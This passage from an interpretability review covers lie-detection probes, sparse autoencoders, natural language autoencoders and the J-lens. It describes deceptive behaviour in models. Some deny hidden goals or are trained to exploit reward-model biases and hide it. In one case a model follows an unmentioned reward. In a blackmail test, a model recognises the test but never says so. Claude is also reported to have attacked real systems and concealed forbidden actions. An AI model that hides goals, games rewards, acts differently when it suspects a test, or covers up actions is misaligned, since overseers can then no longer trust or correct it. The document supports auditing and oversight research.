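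In the clearest test, two models denied having a hidden goal that only one of them had. Without the models' reasoning, the two sets of transcripts had the same structure, so the text didn't reveal which model was lying. The probe separated the two sets with an AUC of 0.995. At a threshold chosen beforehand, it caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials.

A powerful probe can do a lot of computation itself, but it couldn't have computed the answer from the text alone. It may have detected the model's familiarity with the goal instead of the lie. But the team often scored a probe by the difference between a "Yes" and a "No" answer to the same follow-up question, which should cancel out anything that affects both answers equally. The probe had also learned mainly from ordinary contradictions, not from models with hidden goals. The result is therefore strong evidence that quite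 different kinds of lies have something in common inside these models, although not necessarily a single direction. It doesn't show that the models intended to deceive anyone, because Hollinsworth and colleagues deliberately looked for known falsehoods, not intentions.

### Probes built from SAE features

If a sparse autoencoder had a clean feature for the concept a researcher wants, a probe on a few of its features should need fewer examples than a plain probe and be easier to understand. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 classification tasks, mainly with Gemma 2 9B. For each task, they selected the 16 or 128 features whose average activity differed most between the two classes and trained a linear probe on those alone.

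The team compared the results with five standard kinds of probe that used the activations directly. The SAE probes did best on only 2.2% of the tasks. To simulate a researcher choosing between methods, the team also picked the best method on validation data, with and without the SAE probes as options. Including them slightly reduced average performance. The SAE probes gave no consistent advantage when examples were scarce or one class was rare, and they did worse than a plain probe when many labels were wrong.

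The apparent advantage of SAE probes also shrank under a fairer comparison. SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the text beat plain probes on 19.6% of the tasks tested when the plain probes used only the last token, but on only 8.7% when the plain probes could also use the whole text.

SAE probes often transferred less well too. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUC of 0.99 in English text but only 0.64 in French text, and it wasn't active at all on the French phrase. Even for a concept as concrete as a living room, a feature with a sensible label can detect particular words rather than the concept.

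Labels on SAE features can help researchers discover what a probe has learned. In a task of distinguishing human writing from ChatGPT's, one feature had an AUC of 0.82 but responded mainly to punctuation. The ChatGPT texts in the dataset were more likely to end in a full stop. The SAE was convenient but not essential, because the team could reach the same conclusion by running a plain probe on other text and checking where it scored highest.

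These comparisons weaken the inference that a model lacks a concept because an SAE's dictionary has no feature for it. A plain probe may still detect a concept such as deception or injustice from information that the SAE discarded or split among many features. The probe's success would not show that the model has a single unit for that concept, since the probe might be adding up many weaker signals that the model never combines.

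## Audits of production models and descriptions of activations in words

A description in words can distinguish "the user is testing the model" from "the model is testing the user", which neither a deception probe's score for one concept nor an SAE's list of active features can do. Several recent methods therefore train a language model to translate activations into sentences, and Anthropic has used one of them to audit its models before release.

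### How a natural language autoencoder works

*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which rebuilds an activation from a few short paragraphs of English instead of the few dictionary entries an SAE uses. An NLA has two parts, which both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser describes an activation in words, and the reconstructor estimates the activation from that description alone.

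To give the verbaliser an activation, the researchers insert it into a prompt in place of the vector that would normally represent a token. The prompt asks for a description of the vector's content, and the verbaliser writes up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads these, and a learned formula turns its own activation at the last token into an estimate of the original. If h is the original activation, z the description and R(z) the estimate, training tries to minimise the average of

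‖h − R(z)‖²

Suppose h is (0.6, 0.8). If one description leads the reconstructor to estimate (0.6, 0.6), the error is 0.04. If another leads it to estimate (1, 0), the error is 0.8. Reinforcement learning trains the verbaliser by having it write several descriptions and making the kinds that earn a higher reward more likely. A lower error earns a higher reward, so training would favour the first description. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns to make better estimates from the verbaliser's descriptions.

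Nothing in this process rewards a description for being true. A claim that the text mentions a certain king would earn a high reward if it helped the reconstructor reproduce the activation accurately, even if the text never mentioned the king. The two parts could also develop a code that people can't understand. In some early runs, the descriptions did become garbled while the reconstructions improved.

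The team now prevents this mainly by giving both parts a better starting point for reinforcement learning. It first trains them on summaries of ordinary text written by another model, Claude Opus 4.5, which was instructed to work out what a language model must be "thinking about" where the text stops. After this training alone, the reconstructions account for 30–40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raises the figure to 60–80%. However, the descriptions may sound like a model's thoughts partly because the summaries used in training did.

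### How accurate the descriptions are

The team trained NLAs on three Claude models and tested them in five settings where the activations should contain known information, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training for all three models, but some gains were small. For example, the NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 improved from 83% to 86% on one classification test. A language model that read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so they don't show that NLAs find anything that simpler methods would miss.

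To check whether the descriptions relied on a private code, the researchers paraphrased them, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information they relied on must be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

However, the descriptions contain many false claims, and training hardly changed how often they occurred. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred at several neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one. Among false claims, deleting those related to the subject did more harm than deleting unrelated ones, as one would expect if a plausible substitute helps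 the reconstructor approximate the original activation.

These checks all test claims about the text. A claim that the model suspects something is much harder to check, and a verbaliser that invents a chronicle could also report a suspicion the model doesn't have. Like any powerful probe, it could infer something from the activation that the original model never inferred. This ability may also let it detect concepts that have no direction in activation space.

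### Editing a description to change an answer

The reconstructor can turn an edited description into an activation, which makes a causal test possible. In one experiment, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but its background instructions included a formula that rewarded even numbers. Opus almost always answered with an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the NLA's descriptions.

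The team took the description at the token where the information seemed strongest and changed "reward" to "penalty". They then computed a steering vector:

v = R(edited description) − R(original description)

Adding this vector at the same token made odd answers much more common, and had a larger effect than adding a random vector. The edit did not insert an odd number or the word "odd", so it probably changed how the model interpreted the formula, not just which answer it was likely to give.

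This is some of the best evidence that a description can capture a proposition that affects the model's behaviour. But "reward" and "penalty" are different concepts, so a good list of features could distinguish them too. A stricter test would rearrange the same words, for example by changing "even numbers earn a reward and odd numbers a penalty" to "odd numbers earn a reward and even numbers a penalty". The behaviour also depended on small details of the prompt, and the team could not reproduce it in the public version of the model.

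A similar edit to a description of a planned rhyme was less reliable. Opus was completing a couplet about a carrot, and the description suggested that it planned to end with "rabbit". Replacing "rabbit" with "mouse" in the description, and changing related words to match, produced the new rhyme about half the time. Some of the other completions were odd, including one about "a mouse in a house of a cat".

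### Beliefs about tests that a model doesn't mention

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also used NLAs to audit Opus 4.6 before its release. An early version sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one conversation where it switched to Russian, the descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user for a native Russian speaker even before the user mentioned vodka. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers replaced the vodka with champagne.

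The team guessed that some training examples had prompts translated into English but answers left in the original language, and they found such examples when they searched the training data. This evidence comes from outside the model, so it supports the NLA's account of the behaviour better than another reading of the activations could.

The audit's other main finding was that Opus 4.6 often seemed to recognise tests without saying so. One test checks whether a model will blackmail an engineer called Kyle. The model can read a company's email, where it learns that Kyle plans to replace it and is having an affair. In one run, Opus did not blackmail him, and its written reasoning did not mention suspecting a test. But an NLA description of its activations contained the words "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

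Nobody can observe directly whether Opus believed this, so the team checked whether the NLA's results changed when the belief should have changed. For each conversation, they generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses. They counted the model as aware of the test if another language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions referred to a test. This automatic grader agreed with two researchers 97% of the time on 186 descriptions they graded by hand.

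When Anthropic staff used the company's coding tool for ordinary work, the method flagged 2 of 50 conversations, both about designing tests. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 test sets, and in seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test. Steering the model towards or away from test awareness moved the flag rate in the expected direction. Rewriting the prompts of eleven sets to sound more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged in every set, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

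The rates are useful only for comparisons because they depend on how many tokens are checked. If each token had the same independent chance of being flagged, a rate of 4% per conversation over 50 tokens would imply about 0.08% per token, and checking 100 tokens would raise the rate to almost 8%. On the blackmail test, the NLA detected less awareness than the model expressed in writing, partly because the 50 tokens covered little of a long response.

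It is also unclear what the descriptions detect. One description counted as showing awareness of a test included the statement that the text was consistent with the format of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming problems. A model could recognise that format without suspecting that it is being tested. Making a prompt more realistic removes both the familiar format and the suspicion, so that experiment can't separate the two. The steering experiment is better because it leaves the prompt unchanged. However, its steering vectors came from prompts stating that the model was in a test, so it isn't surprising that descriptions of the steered activations mentioned tests.

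### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle answers a researcher's question about an activation, such as "Is the model aware that this is a test?", whereas an NLA describes an activation without being given a question. Adam Karvonen and colleagues introduced these oracles in December 2025. They trained language models on questions with known answers and on other tasks, including recovering the text around an activation. According to a summary by MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, the best oracles did at least as well as earlier methods of reading activations on four practical tasks, and better than any other method on three.

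In one task, a model had learned a secret word, and the researchers asked the oracle what it was. Anthropic reports that the oracles had been trained only on the original model's activations but could still answer questions about versions that were trained further. This matters for audits because a hidden goal may appear only in a later version.

But the question put to an activation oracle can suggest an answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the oracles' answers were often too vague to prove wrong, and that they confidently invented details when pressed. Many apparent successes could have come from inferring the nearby text and paraphrasing it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that small changes to a question's wording could change the scores by about 10%. The similarly titled post *Current activation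 oracles are hard to use* attributes the problems to how oracles are currently trained, and recommends training them to admit uncertainty.

### Words the model is ready to say

For each token in a model's vocabulary, the J-lens, which the neuron studies used, estimates how much an activation would push the model toward outputting that token, now or later in the text. It doesn't need a second language model. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic introduced it in July 2026 in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*.

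To build the lens for one layer, the researchers calculate how small changes in an activation h there would affect the activation h′ at the final layer. They average the resulting Jacobians over many positions in a thousand prompts:

J = average of ∂h′/∂h

The score for a word is then roughly

u · (Jh)

where u is the vector that the model itself uses to score that word at the final layer. Sorting the scores gives a list of the words that the activation most favours.

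The averaging determines which concepts the lens can detect. If a change along a direction raises the score for "spider" by 1 in every prompt, the average is 1, and the lens will associate that direction with spiders. But the function vector for "opposite" raises the scores of different words in different prompts. If it raised the score for "cold" by 3 in one prompt out of a thousand and not at all in the others, the average would be only 0.003. The relation would therefore show up clearly only if the vector also raised the score for a word such as "opposite" across many prompts.

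Gurnee and colleagues define the J-space as the set of activations that can be built from a small number of these word directions, usually no more than 25. The J-space accounts for at most 10% of the variance in activations at any layer, but it strongly influences some kinds of reasoning. Given "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", Claude Sonnet 4.5 answers "8", and the word "spider" appears in the lens while the model works out the answer. When the researchers replaced the "spider" direction with the "ant" direction, the answer changed to "6". Swaps like this produced the expected new answer in 70% of 50 prompts.

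To test whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation, researchers found directions for the unspoken concepts by comparing average activations, without using the lens. They then split each direction into parts inside and outside the J-space. The inside part typically held only 10–15% of the variance, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of 90 prompts, compared with 28% for the outside part. When they also stopped the concept from re-entering the J-space at later layers, the success rate for the outside part fell to 6%.

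One direction can also affect the answers to several questions. Replacing the direction for "France" with the one for "China" changed the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Such swaps test fairly directly whether a representation keeps its meaning when the question changes. They succeeded in 76 of 192 trials with countries, months, animals and numbers, most often with countries and rarely with numbers.

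### What the J-lens can't see

The lens detects only content that the model could express, and its basic form detects only content that fits into a single token. Its output for roughly the first third of the layers is mostly meaningless. The newer version described by Ayonrinde and Lindsey detects the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but its output is still a list of words.

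Gurnee and colleagues found several cases where a model uses information outside the J-space. In one, Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage that had line breaks at a regular width. It put line breaks in about the right place, but no numbers appeared in the lens. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, numbers did appear, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties changed the answer from 46 to 65. The same swap had no effect on the line breaks.

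In another case, the model read a passage in Spanish, and the researchers replaced the Spanish direction with the French one. When they asked for a famous author in the passage's language, the answer changed from García Márquez to Victor Hugo. But when they asked the model to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish. The word "Spanish" was in the J-space both times, but only the answer about the author depended on it.

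A concept's absence from the lens doesn't show that the model lacks it, or even that the concept is tacit. For example, the width of a line must be available to the model somewhere, and a probe might find it. The researchers warn that a sufficiently practised form of misbehaviour might not pass through the J-space. If a language model had something like the chess program's habit of bringing its queen out early, that would be a good example.

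In another version of the blackmail test, while Sonnet 4.5 read about the affair, the lens showed "leverage" and "blackmail" but also "fake" and "fictional". Removing the directions for 28 words related to tests and fiction reduced the share of runs in which the model wrote that the situation was a test from 71% to 3%, and raised the number of blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 in 180 runs. This is stronger evidence than a description alone, because it shows that recognising the test affected what the model did. The model still refused in most of the modified runs, often on ethical grounds.

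But a list of words gives little information about the model's attitude to them. Sonnet attempted no blackmail in the 180 unmodified runs, so "leverage" could mean that it recognised the opportunity, considered taking it or was preparing to refuse. An NLA's description could distinguish these possibilities, but it might be wrong.

Much of the public discussion was about consciousness, because the paper compares the J-space to a global workspace. According to global workspace theory, people become conscious of information when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace*, find several close similarities between the J-space and the workspace in the human brain, but discuss the limits of the comparison and propose further tests. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that language models have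 no obvious equivalent of the brain's separate processors or feedback loops. Bergmann (2026), in *What Anthropic’s J-space research means for the future of AI*, writes that many readers wrongly thought Anthropic was claiming its models are conscious. The swap experiments are informative about concepts whether or not the models are conscious.

### Searching for a goal that researchers planted

Nobody knows for certain what hidden goals an ordinary model has, so Samuel Marks and colleagues created a model with a known one for *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). They first trained a version of Claude on documents about a fictitious Oxford study of reward models, the systems that score a chatbot's answers during training. The study had supposedly found 52 biases that all reward models share, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate and lower scores to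 answers that advise seeing a doctor. Further training then taught the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

Marks and colleagues reported that the model also exploited biases among the five left out of the second stage, which suggests that it had learned a general aim rather than 47 separate habits. Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong with the model without knowing how it had been trained. Three succeeded, using a mixture of SAEs, searches of the training data and attempts to provoke revealing behaviour. The fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed.

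Later work replaced the human teams with AI agents. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues cite a study by Bricken and colleagues in which the agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the same data as the model, but failed with one whose training data left out the invented documents. The successful SAE may therefore have worked partly by letting the agents search those documents.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA and an SAE on general text that didn't include the documents, then gave them to an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. When the agent had the NLA and could talk to the model, it could identify the cause of the behaviour without seeing any training data. In a typical success, it asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found descriptions that connected chocolate with known biases of reward models. The SAE didn't reliably help. It had a feature for chocolate in recipes but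 apparently none for the general idea of a reward model's bias.

This gives descriptions an advantage in cases where a list of features isn't enough. Chocolate and medical advice have nothing obvious in common, and the NLA supplied the explanation that connects them. But it didn't significantly increase the number of separate habits the agent found. It also didn't help when the agent could search only the first-stage training data, because the agent soon found the invented documents there.

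It is less clear whether the agent found a goal. A report counted as a success if it established that the model knew its biases were a documented phenomenon, for example by naming the Oxford study. The model could know this without wanting to exploit the biases.

The NLA may also have already contained information about the study, since both of its parts started as copies of the model under investigation. The effect of the layer suggests that this isn't the whole explanation, because the choice of layer should matter much less if the verbaliser were only recalling the documents. An NLA trained just before the middle of the model mentioned reward models, while one trained two-thirds of the way through mentioned particular biases but not reward models. A better test for a goal would be to remove its proposed representation and check whether the habits involving chocolate, medical advice and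 the rest all weakened together.

Other tools have found similar signs. Gurnee and colleagues report that the J-lens showed the words "reward" and "bias" in a model trained to exploit such biases, and "secretly" and "trick" in one inclined to write malicious code. Shone and Dunlap compared the neurons of specially trained models with those of the original versions, and the comparison helped an auditor find hidden behaviours.

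Planted goals may be easier to find than natural ones. The invented documents gave this model an explicit account of its own behaviour, including words such as "reward model" and "bias" that an NLA or the J-lens could produce. A goal that emerged gradually from rewards might not be linked to any such words. If that goal were also tacit, an accurate description of any single activation could still omit it.

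### Anthropic's change of priorities

Lindsey's December 2026 update gives several reasons for the Anthropic team's move away from full decomposition. One is that Claude and other AI systems had misbehaved in ways that needed investigating, including attacking real computer systems and trying to cover up forbidden actions. Another is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so reading what they write reveals less. Lindsey cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at such unwritten reasoning than earlier Claude models, and OpenAI's report that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

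The team will work more on monitoring activations and study models at several levels of description, as well as tracing the causes of bad behaviour. Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a move from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to work on practical problems.

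These decisions suggest that two of the leading groups no longer expect a complete list of a model's parts soon enough to meet the needs that Lindsey describes. They don't show that full decomposition is impossible, or that abstract concepts lack activation patterns. Those needs would be urgent even if a complete decomposition were only ten years away. The teams also still use internal evidence, since monitoring activations depends on it.

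The newer methods can't yet do all of this work either. An NLA generates about 500 tokens to describe one activation, so running it on every token during a model's training is impractical, whereas probes and SAEs may use little enough compute. NLAs are better suited to investigating a particular failure, such as a model answering in Russian. The researchers who investigated that failure needed only one good hypothesis and a way to check it. To rule out a hidden goal, they would need a method that reliably finds such goals, including those the model can't put into words.
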